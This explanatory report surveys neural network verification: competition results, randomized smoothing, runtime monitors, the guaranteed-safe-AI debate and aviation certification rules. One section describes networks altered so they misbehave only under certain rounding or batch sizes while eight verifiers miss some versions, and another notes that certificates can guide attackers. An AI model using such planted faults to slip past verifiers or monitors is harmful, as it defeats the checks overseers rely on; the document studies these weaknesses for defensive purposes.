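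The designers of several benchmarks removed the easy images, so the shares in the table don't show how many ordinary images a verifier can handle. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, included results for complete test sets with his 2026 benchmark. He trained six networks to be easy to verify and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs reached the limit.

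Two of the networks had to withstand changes of two brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Correct on untouched images | Correct and proved robust | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower proved score. If all the unfinished checks had ended in proofs, its score would have reached about 75%, slightly above the standard network's. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier was too slow to show it. The 1,433 unfinished checks alone would take about 17 days on one machine. A company choosing by proved score would pick the less accurate network, partly because computing time was limited.

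Training for verifiability has nevertheless improved. For changes of eight brightness levels, the best of these networks has a proved score of 35.49% and labels 57.19% of untouched images correctly. The 2020 network on RobustBench has a proved score of 32.24% and labels 44.73% of untouched images correctly. The new network still mislabels more than six times as many untouched images as the leading adversarially trained network, which has no such guarantee.

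### Comparison with networks in products

Developers of the leading commercial language models don't usually publish the models' sizes, but the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. No network in the competition was close to that size. The Llama model has about 3,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and more than five million times as many as the ViT networks.

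SafeNLP is the benchmark closest to a language product. It concerns questions that a chatbot should answer honestly, such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A small network then sorts the sentences into two classes. The verifier checks only the small network, over a region of inputs that contains the known rewordings of a sentence. A company could use such a network to filter the messages that reach a large model, but the proof would not cover the large model or the language model that produced the numbers.

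Carmakers seldom publish the sizes of their networks either, but the images in the competition are much smaller than those from a car's camera. One benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLO, a well-known program for finding objects in pictures. Its images are 52 by 52 pixels, and a high-definition video frame has about 770 times as many. The winner solved 66 of the 72 checks, all with proofs. The property being checked required only that at least one of the network's many predictions still found the object.

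The traffic sign benchmark is also close to what a car needs, and no tool proved any property on it in either year. In 2026 the winning tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 checks and got no answer on the rest. A counterexample is a single bad input, so tools can often find one in networks far too large for a proof. A company might therefore find a verifier more useful for finding faults than for providing guarantees.

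These results support the view that verifiers are too weak for language models and for the networks that process images from a car's main cameras, but they don't support it for every product. Some useful networks are small, such as the one from Collins Aerospace, on which seven tools solved all 62 checks. If companies leave verifiers unused for networks like that, the reason must be something other than network size.

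### Randomized smoothing as an alternative for large networks

Bound propagation methods push intervals or linear bounds through a network, and the time and memory they need grow with the network. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) consider them infeasible for complex models or inputs with many dimensions. Randomized smoothing, a method by Cohen and colleagues, has the network label many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It avoids the problem because it uses only the network's outputs.

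Randomized smoothing's guarantee comes from a worst case. Suppose the top label has probability p under noise of strength σ. In the network most vulnerable to attack, that label's region would have a flat boundary at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the input. If an attacker moves the input a distance r towards the boundary, the top label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The runner-up's probability, initially q, rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). The label can't change until the two probabilities are equal, which happens when r reaches the radius R in Cohen and colleagues' formula. In the example where R was about 0.64, both labels would have a probability of one half at that distance.

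The user can only estimate p and q from samples, so to be cautious the formula uses a low estimate of p and a high estimate of q, as Cullen and colleagues explain. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. Across 10,000 images, that allows about ten wrong certificates on average. In theory, a sound verifier never issues a wrong certificate, though the competition shows that real verifiers contain bugs.

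The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Suppose the network gives every noisy copy the same label, σ is 0.5 and the accepted chance of error is 0.1%. With 1,000 copies, the user can conclude only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.2. With 100,000 copies the radius is about 1.9, so a hundred times as much computing extends it by just over half. If the network takes a millisecond per copy, the larger run takes 100 seconds. The copies are independent, so several processors can share the work, but the total amount of computing stays the same. Returning the most common label without a certificate takes far fewer copies.

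Smoothing scales well to large networks, but the same radius gives less protection against changes to the whole image as the image gets larger. The radius limits the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all the pixels. If an attacker changes every colour value by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers about three brightness levels on a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, but less than half a level on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

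Another approach limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, called the Lipschitz constant. The developer trains the network to leave a gap between classes and to decline to answer when an input falls in that gap. Cullen and colleagues report that this approach can be ten times faster than smoothing but works with fewer network designs and often gives smaller radii.

Smoothing also proves only that a label stays the same. It can't show that a collision-avoidance network gives the right advice when another aircraft is close, or that a part's predicted lifetime falls as it wears out. For requirements like these, a company still needs a verifier and a network small enough for the verifier to handle.

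## Why a proved property may not make a product safe

Several verifiers settled every check on the aircraft-parts network from Collins Aerospace, so a company with a similar network can get a proof. But the proof is about a mathematical function, and the company wants to know what a machine will do. The proof's usefulness depends on whether the property matches what people need and whether the function matches the program in the product.

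### Properties that nobody can write down

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) divides the properties that people verify into three kinds. Geometric properties, such as robustness, depend only on distances between inputs. Hyper-properties must hold for every possible input, including those unlike anything in the training data. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean.

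The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have domain-specific properties. Their five inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so an engineer can express "the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer" as a range for each input. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties this way.

A pedestrian detector takes pixel brightness values as input, and a value of 140 may come from a coat, a wall or the sky. Nobody knows a formula over pixels that is true of every image containing a pedestrian and false of all others. If somebody found one, the carmaker could use it to detect pedestrians and wouldn't need a neural network.

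Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "data manifold" for the inputs a network will receive in operation, and note that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore settle for proving robustness around sample images.

Suppose a proof covers changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel in a photograph of a person in a dark coat against a pale wall. If the person moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by perhaps 100 levels, so the proof doesn't cover the new image, even though it looks almost the same. Researchers can also prove robustness to small shifts, but each such extension covers only a change that somebody thought of and could describe exactly.

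Even a property with a clear meaning can become less precise when users encode it for the verifier. Suppose one input records a switch, with 0 for off and 1 for on. Listing the two values separately makes the verifier consider more cases, so users commonly allow everything between 0 and 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample with the switch at 0.97, a position that doesn't exist. This mistake doesn't invalidate a proof, because a proof for the whole range covers both real positions, but an engineer may waste a day on a failure that can't happen.

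### Wrong answers with certificates

A robustness certificate can apply to a wrong label as well as a right one. Researchers know the true label of every test photograph, so they can count only the certificates for correct labels. Cullen and colleagues point out that a company can't do this for a new photograph from a customer. The company is running the network because it doesn't know the true label.

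Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label with probability 0.75 whatever the picture shows. If there is one other label, with probability 0.25, and the noise strength σ is 0.5, the formula for randomized smoothing gives

R = (0.5/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)) ≈ 0.34.

A classifier that gives every picture the same answer is useless, yet every picture gets a valid certificate with a radius of 0.34, because changing the picture never changes the answer.

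An attacker can exploit the same fact by moving a picture so far into the region of a wrong label that the system issues a certificate for that label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that you can't tell from a certificate whether anybody has tampered with a picture. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out places to search for adversarial examples, so they want companies to show certificates only to trusted people.

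The usual reply is that certificates still restrict an attacker whose powers are limited. Suppose an attacker can change a picture by no more than 0.3, and the company receives a picture with a certificate of radius 0.34. The original is within 0.3 of the picture received, so the network gives both the same label. The attacker therefore can't have changed the label, and if it is wrong, the network would have made the same mistake on the original.

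Cullen and colleagues accept this when the company knows the attacker's limit. They also accept that partial protection is better than none, but fear that customers who hear the word "guarantee" will drop their other defences.

The reply is much weaker if nobody knows the limit, and an attacker who can edit the picture freely has little reason to stop at a small change. Certificates are therefore probably most useful where physics sets the limit, as with a sensor whose noise an engineer can measure.

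### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while computers round. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, which is enough to store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The next whole number doesn't fit, so the computer rounds it back down. As a result, in 32-bit arithmetic,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images the computer handles at once.

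Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built an attack that exploits differences in how computers do arithmetic. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and they connected the unit so that one of the two results made the network give wrong labels. The altered network labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version reacted to the order of addition. With the same software and graphics processor, it labelled 0.11% of digits correctly when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten.

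They then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks. All eight caught the version that reacted to the number of images, but none caught the one that reacted to whether numbers were 32-bit or 64-bit, or the hardest version, which reacted to rare orders of addition. However, the hardest version didn't misbehave on any setup the researchers tried.

The developers had described their verifiers as sound, and many had taken care over rounding in the verifiers' own calculations. But those calculations bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, which no product uses. Szász and colleagues don't propose a fix, but they expect that a verifier would have to match the product's precision and order of addition, which is feasible only if the product always adds in the same order.

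Someone has to plant a fault like this. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined whether rounding also causes false certificates by accident. He tested three ordinary image networks with a certifier that does its own calculations exactly. For changes of the usual size, his search found no test image with a false certificate. It found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter.

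Murray then tampered with the networks. In the digit network, he added a million to every unit in one layer and cancelled the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it causes large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

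Rounding is probably a small concern compared with the choice of property for a company that trains its own network, but a bigger one for a company that buys or downloads one. Murray also built a certifier that accounts for rounding in the product and takes milliseconds per image. It works only on simple network designs, but on most of his test networks it certified nearly as many images as the exact method. Software has checked the mathematics behind the certifier, but not the program he used in the experiments.

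Rounding can break other properties too. SoftSign, a function used in some networks, never decreases as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes decreases. A part's predicted lifetime could therefore rise slightly in the product as the part wears out, despite a proof that it never rises. Networks that use whole numbers avoid the problem with the order of addition, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that these networks need different verification methods from those in the mainstream tools.

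The verification competition has also had to deal with rounding. For example, if a network outputs 2·x1, with x1 between −1 and 1, the property that its output never exceeds 2 is true. But if the organisers allow a margin of 0.0001, a tool can submit x1 = 1.00005 as a counterexample, which gives 2.0001. One tool's proof and another tool's counterexample then both seem correct.

Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers tightened the rules in 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run it through the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample counts in full and overrules other tools' proofs. If the output breaks the property only when a margin of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. They admit that the reference run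 also rounds its numbers, so borderline cases could come out differently on another machine.

### From the verified file to the running program

A verifier usually reads a network from a file in the ONNX format. Developers mostly train networks in other software and then convert them to ONNX, a process that Cordeiro and colleagues describe as largely manual and unverified. The software that runs the file may also merge layers or choose a different algorithm to run faster. The format itself can be interpreted in different ways, since its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula.

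These differences can be large enough to notice. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study in which the same training run gave accuracies 2.9% apart on different platforms. In another, which included camera noise and image processing, the difference was 6%. Engineers could in principle verify the running code itself, as Airbus does for flight control software, but existing software verifiers have difficulty handling the size and complexity of neural network code.

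Cordeiro and colleagues blame missing support from programming languages. Suppose a program brakes when a network estimates that an obstacle is near. An engineer needs three proofs:

1. The network's output stays within certain limits for certain inputs.
2. Those limits still mean the right thing after the program has converted sensor readings into the network's inputs and its outputs back into metres.
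3. A program that receives correct distances brakes in time.

Most neural network verifiers only prove properties of the network itself, and the engineer has to connect those proofs to the rest of the system by hand. A conversion mistake, such as using feet in place of metres, would leave the proof valid but make a car that relies on the network unsafe. Vehicle, an experimental language, lets the engineer write the requirement in the problem's own terms, translates it for a verifier and passes the result to a system for proofs about whole programs, but it works with few verifiers. CAISAR, another experimental platform, works with many more but doesn't connect their results to the larger program.

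The verifier could also contain a bug. The verifier Marabou can write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check each step. This would help the competition's organisers, who can check counterexamples but not proofs. A checker that uses exact arithmetic is more trustworthy but slower.

The properties that verifiers check are written in a language called VNN-LIB, whose original version had no formal grammar. Tool developers each wrote their own program to read it, and those programs accepted slightly different files. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could also need a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the language a precise grammar and define the exact mathematical problem that each file represents.

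The new version also requires users to state what type of number the network uses. If they choose "real", they explicitly allow the verifier to ignore rounding. The proof may still fail in the product, but anyone who reads the file can see the risk. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the 2026 main track had a version in the new language and that the tools could handle most of them. The network file remains a weak point because ONNX still has no formal definition. In 2024, a group began work on a version of ONNX for safety-related systems, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

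### Why retraining voids a proof

A verifier calculates its bounds from the network's weights, so it has to calculate new bounds when the weights change. In the small network from the previous section, changing one weight can make the proved property false. The output was y = h1 + h2, and the proof showed that y is at most 3. Suppose retraining changes the formula to y = h1 + 1.6·h2. With x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, so y is 3.2. Real retraining changes millions of weights at once. Repeating the original training doesn't reproduce the verified weights either, because random choices and differences between machines lead to different weights each time.

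A VNN-LIB 2.0 file can now refer to several networks, which makes it easier to compare the old network with the new one. If the old output never exceeds 2 and a verifier proves that the new output is always within 0.5 of it, the new output never exceeds 2.5, and the original property still holds. The user can also declare that the two networks have the same structure, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one for the other.

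This is most promising when a company has only stored the weights with fewer digits to make the network faster. A company that retrains the network to correct mistakes wants some answers to change. If they change a lot, the comparison fails and somebody has to start again.

### The dispute over proofs about the world

Some researchers want proofs to cover what an AI system does to the world around it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a similar proposal, in which a machine that makes DNA to order would have to prove each sequence is safe for humans.

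Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects to such plans in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, although he likes formal verification and wants it to be one approach among several. He maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool with about a million users. One of his objections is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. This is still true for most properties. Murray mentions recent work that produces robustness certificates for models with billions of parameters, but those certificates cover only the stability of an answer.

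Hatfield-Dodds's more fundamental objection is that somebody has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, which may be as hard as showing directly that the system is safe. For example, to prove a DNA sequence harmless, one would need to predict its effects on a human body, which biologists are nowhere near being able to do. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out what could go wrong and why.

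Other critics add that a proof covers a design, so an inspector still has to confirm that the actual machine follows it and has no faulty parts or hidden changes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't even tell whether the model answering is the one the proof covers.

Defenders of the proposals reply that the critics address the most ambitious version. A proof might need to show only that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain known pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a computer without the right password. It could also show that a risk stays below some cautious limit, rather than that it is zero.

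The narrower examples are convincing because they barely depend on a model of the world. A machine can compare a DNA sequence with a list, letter by letter, and an engineer can write that requirement down. But the machine will still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. A limit on risk is harder to defend because a risk estimate is only as good as the biology used to calculate it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has considerably changed the direction of a programme it funds in this area. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed in early 2024 to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) offered £18 million for a single team to lead the machine learning part. By November, ARIA (2025) had called off the selection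 and widened its plans for mathematical tools from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on those tools and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to rapid progress in AI. The programme takes proposals in quarterly rounds, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way.

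Whatever the reason for it, the new direction fits the critics' argument, because software requirements are much easier to write down than requirements for the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself, since he expects learned systems to keep outperforming explicit programs at many tasks.

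### Runtime monitors and simple fallbacks

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and build something verifiable around it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces to work by Sha in 2001. Engineers first used it to test complicated new controllers on critical systems without putting those systems at risk. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions. A safe controller can do only something simple, such as stop. A runtime monitor watches the machine and switches control between the two.

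*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the safe controller only has to be simple enough to verify and able to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, even if it does the job poorly. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor hands control to it early enough.

Take an imaginary delivery vehicle that a network drives at up to 10 metres per second. Its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and slow it by 5 metres per second every second. With speed v, response time t and deceleration a, it needs

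v·t + v²/(2a) = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 12 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ahead ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another metre between checks, so the monitor has to brake when an obstacle is within 13 metres. The vehicle will then stop before it hits any stationary obstacle, whatever the network does. The calculation doesn't involve the network's weights, so it survives every retraining.

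The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the world, but only a few, and engineers can test them. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 2.5 metres per second every second, so it would need 22 metres to stop. A monitor set for a dry road would let it hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Always setting the monitor for the worst road would be safer, but the vehicle would brake so often that customers might complain.

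A second copy of the network would make a poor fallback, because both copies would probably fail on the same image. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor so that they share fewer weaknesses. This also eases the specification problem, because a monitor with a laser sensor can detect that something solid is ahead without determining whether it is a person. An engineer can specify that the vehicle must stop for anything solid within 13 metres, although it will then also stop for a cardboard box.

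Aviation has gone furthest in turning the idea into a standard. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, to help applicants show an aviation authority that such a design keeps a drone's flight safe. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general. It treats monitoring in operation as an alternative for functions where developers can't provide the usual proof of quality during design. The monitor and the other protective parts must meet their own design requirements.

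Industry has taken an interest. The group that explained the reasoning behind the revision (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) included people from Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the German Aerospace Center. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes putting learned components inside an architecture of this kind. *GURU* cites research on flight control and spacecraft. There seems to be no public count of how many products in service protect a neural network this way.

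A vehicle can also fail its mission even though a monitor keeps it safe. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing work concentrates on immediate dangers such as collisions. A vehicle could avoid every obstacle and still use up its budget before reaching the next checkpoint.

The design fails when there is no simple, safe action to fall back on. The delivery vehicle can stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. An airliner over an ocean has to keep flying, so its fallback needs to be a complete, if basic, autopilot. A diagnostic system can withhold its answer and refer the patient to a doctor, but this is safe only if a doctor is available in time.

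In other cases a fallback exists, but no monitor can detect when it is needed. A language model can always decline to answer, but a monitor would have to detect harmful text to trigger the refusal, and nobody can write "harmful" as a formula over words any more than "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. A company can train a second network to classify the text, but that network is also a learned system that nobody has verified. If the model can also send emails or delete files, the monitor has to intervene before the model acts, because switching to a fallback afterwards won't undo the damage.

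## Aviation: approval rules made for hand-written software

An aviation authority must approve software before an aircraft can carry it in service. Aviation is therefore a good test of the explanation that companies leave safety methods unused because standards are missing. Most of the rules for ordinary software come from DO-178C, a guidance document by the standards organisations RTCA and EUROCAE. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it.

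Under DO-178C, a developer has to show that it has met a set of objectives. The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which is set by how much harm a failure could do. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives and the coverage rule for each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
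|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | hazardous | 69 | decision coverage |
| C | major | 62 | statement coverage |
| D | minor | 26 | none |

Researchers who want approval for neural networks have started with the lower levels in this table. *DEM* (2024) reports that by January 2024 they had discussed Levels D and C, but no network had reached Level A.

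### Tracing and coverage in ordinary code

Take an imaginary program for ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after landing and press the aircraft onto the runway. One requirement is that they extend only if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are on the ground. A programmer turns this into a line of code:

if armed and on_ground, extend the spoilers

The developer records which requirement each line of code carries out and which tests check it. An assessor can use this record to find requirements that have no code and code that no requirement calls for.

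Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests run, which is called structural coverage. Suppose the spoilers should extend only when they are armed and the wheels are on the ground, but the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". A test with the spoilers armed and the wheels on the ground runs the line, which is enough for Level C. Level B also requires a test in which the spoilers stay shut, which could have the spoilers unarmed and the aircraft in the air. The faulty program passes both tests. Level A requires tests showing that each condition changes the outcome by itself. One of these has the spoilers armed in the air, and the faulty program fails it by extending them.

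Coverage also reveals code that no test has reached. The engineer then has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

### Full coverage from a single test

The program for a simple ReLU network is a few short loops that multiply inputs by weights, add up the products and replace negative sums with zero. Every unit uses the same code, so one input that activates some units but not others runs every line and produces both outcomes of the comparison with zero. Because the comparison has only one condition, this single test satisfies even the coverage rule for Level A.

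Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, also note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100% coverage. In a network with 300 ReLUs, that test tries only one of up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units.

An engineer can trace any line of the spoiler program to a requirement, but tracing fails for the network because its behaviour depends on thousands of weights. Nobody can say what a single weight is for, and changing it may slightly alter the answers to a great many inputs.

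*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) shows how far a developer can get under DO-178C by going through its Level C objectives one by one for a network that reads airport signs. The researchers declared the trained network to be the software's detailed design, which DO-178C calls its low-level requirements. The code can then trace to the network, because it only has to carry out the network's arithmetic. But the network must also trace to the requirement to read signs correctly, which the researchers recorded as a problem. They used tests to show that the network met this requirement, but found no relevant way to measure how much of the network the tests had covered.

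Level D is easier to meet because it has far fewer objectives and no coverage rule. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concluded that a network could meet all the Level D objectives despite its differences from ordinary software.

### Why more testing can't fill the gap

A developer might hope to make up for the missing evidence by testing the network for a very long time. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

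P = e^(−λT).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the developer needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5%:

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Aviation authorities' guidance sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). To demonstrate this rate, the developer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure. The table gives each level's equivalent for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

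| Level | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 hours |

A single failure during testing would raise the Level A figure to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, retraining the network would reset the count to zero.

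Simulation is faster. A million simulated aircraft flying day and night would complete three billion hours in about four months. But the result would apply only to the simulator unless somebody showed that the simulator reproduces the rare situations in which a real network fails.

Using two different networks would solve the problem only if their failures were independent, which is difficult to show. Suppose each network fails less than three times in 100,000 hours, which takes about 100,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. But fog or a low sun could confuse both networks at once, and ruling out rare joint failures by testing would again take three billion hours.

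Hand-written software has the same problem, since nobody tests a flight control program for three billion hours before it enters service. Authorities accept evidence of how carefully people specified, wrote and checked the software instead of a measured failure rate, and long experience with such software gives them some reason to do so. Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't prove that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹. With a neural network, the developer loses part of the evidence that authorities accept in place of those hours of testing.

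### What a verifier would need to earn credit

A neural network verifier seems like a natural replacement for some of the lost evidence, because a proof covers every input in a region. The verifier would probably need tool qualification before it could receive credit, meaning that the authority counts an objective as met because of the tool's result. The qualification rules are in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, and apply when a developer uses a tool to skip or shorten a check and nobody checks the tool's output.

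DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs). A tool that generates code for the aircraft could insert an error, so for Level A software it needs the strictest level, TQL-1. A tool that only checks software can miss an error but can't insert one, so it usually needs TQL-5, for which the developer documents what the tool must do on the project and shows that it does it. If the developer also uses the tool's result to drop another check on Level A or B software, the tool needs TQL-4, which requires some evidence from the tool's own development.

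Another companion document, DO-333, allows proofs to replace some tests if the developer can show that the method is sound and its assumptions hold. Airbus has met such conditions with its proofs about flight control software. Meeting them for a neural network verifier would take several pieces of work.

- Somebody has to connect the proved property to a requirement, which is hard for robustness because a robust label can still be wrong.
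- The verifier has to give correct answers on networks like the one in the product, and most tools in the 2026 competition made mistakes.
- The proof has to hold for the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer, including the rounding that most verifiers ignore.
- The developer has to keep to the version it qualified, while research tools change from year to year.

Qualification could be easier if the verifier outputs a proof, as Marabou can, because the developer could then qualify a small proof checker instead of the verifier. But a university group has little reason to write the qualification documents, which would take months and wouldn't lead to a paper.

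Training software would be even harder to qualify, because it produces the weights that go on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires qualification only if a developer wants credit for the training process, and prefers developers to rely on that process as little as possible. Most of the evidence then has to come from checks on the finished network, which should make verifiers more valuable.

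### A replacement standard that is still a draft

In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write the missing rules for machine learning. Its statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), assessed whether the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware suited machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods were not enough by themselves.

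The committee has since been writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard treats a network and the data processing around it as a single unit, called a machine learning constituent. This is sensible because engineers then also have to check the data processing, where a mistake such as confusing feet with metres could occur. The developer writes requirements for this unit, manages the data, trains and checks the model, and shows that the version on the aircraft performs as well as the trained one. The existing standards still apply to the code and hardware.

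In August 2025, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee briefed the FAA on the seventh draft of its standard. The briefing, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first edition limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. The standard can't be used above Level C. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned another ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

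In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December, and there is no sign that it has been published since. The committee had planned a companion document with worked examples for the second quarter of 2026, but its target is now June 2027.

The first edition of the standard goes no higher than Level C, which is cautious but makes it less valuable to people who develop verifiers. Proofs are most useful at Levels A and B, where no practical amount of testing is enough. At Levels C and D, a developer can learn much more from tests and early service, so a company has less reason to pay for a proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee hasn't agreed on any initial guidance for Levels A and B.

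### EASA's learning assurance

EASA began with general principles and published a plan for AI in 2020. Its central idea is learning assurance, planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. The developer must also show that the network meets its requirements and handles new inputs and small disturbances.

EASA's development process for neural networks is W-shaped. Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests of each part. EASA adds a second V for data collection, training and checks on the trained network. Developers must verify the network again after moving it to the aircraft's computer.

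One objective is to provide quantifiable guarantees about performance on new inputs. Suppose a camera network labels 10,000 independent test images correctly. By the same calculation as for flight hours, the developer can be 95% confident that the network mislabels fewer than 3 in 10,000 images. At ten images a second, this still allows about 11 errors an hour. A program that tracks objects from one image to the next can ignore an occasional error, but it may fail if the network repeats a mistake for several seconds.

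The calculation also assumes that the test images are independent and resemble those the aircraft will encounter. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance on the use of ML in Aviation?* (2021), NASA's Guillaume Brat compared EASA's draft objectives with his colleagues' tools. He warned that images taken moments apart in a video are nearly the same. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the network looks better than it is. His colleagues divided videos into blocks and discarded the images at the edges of the test blocks.

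Brat thought it reasonable to assume that new data would resemble past data when predicting how fast aircraft climb, because flight records are plentiful and future flights will be much like past ones. He did not think so for recognising runways. For objectives on the network's behaviour and robustness, he suggested Prophecy, a NASA tool that finds rules a network seems to follow and then tries to prove them. This is one way formal proofs can count towards approval under EASA's approach, but EASA doesn't prescribe any particular method.

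*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026), points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. One objective is to define the operational design domain, the written conditions in which the network is meant to work. The researchers had to develop their own method for this, which they tried on a collision-avoidance system. They say the method covers only some of EASA's objectives, so a company would need many more methods and would have to persuade EASA to accept each one.

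In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that assist people or work with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. These levels describe how much a system does by itself and are separate from Levels A to D. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA won't at first accept a network in any part that needs Level A or B. It also won't lower a network's level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

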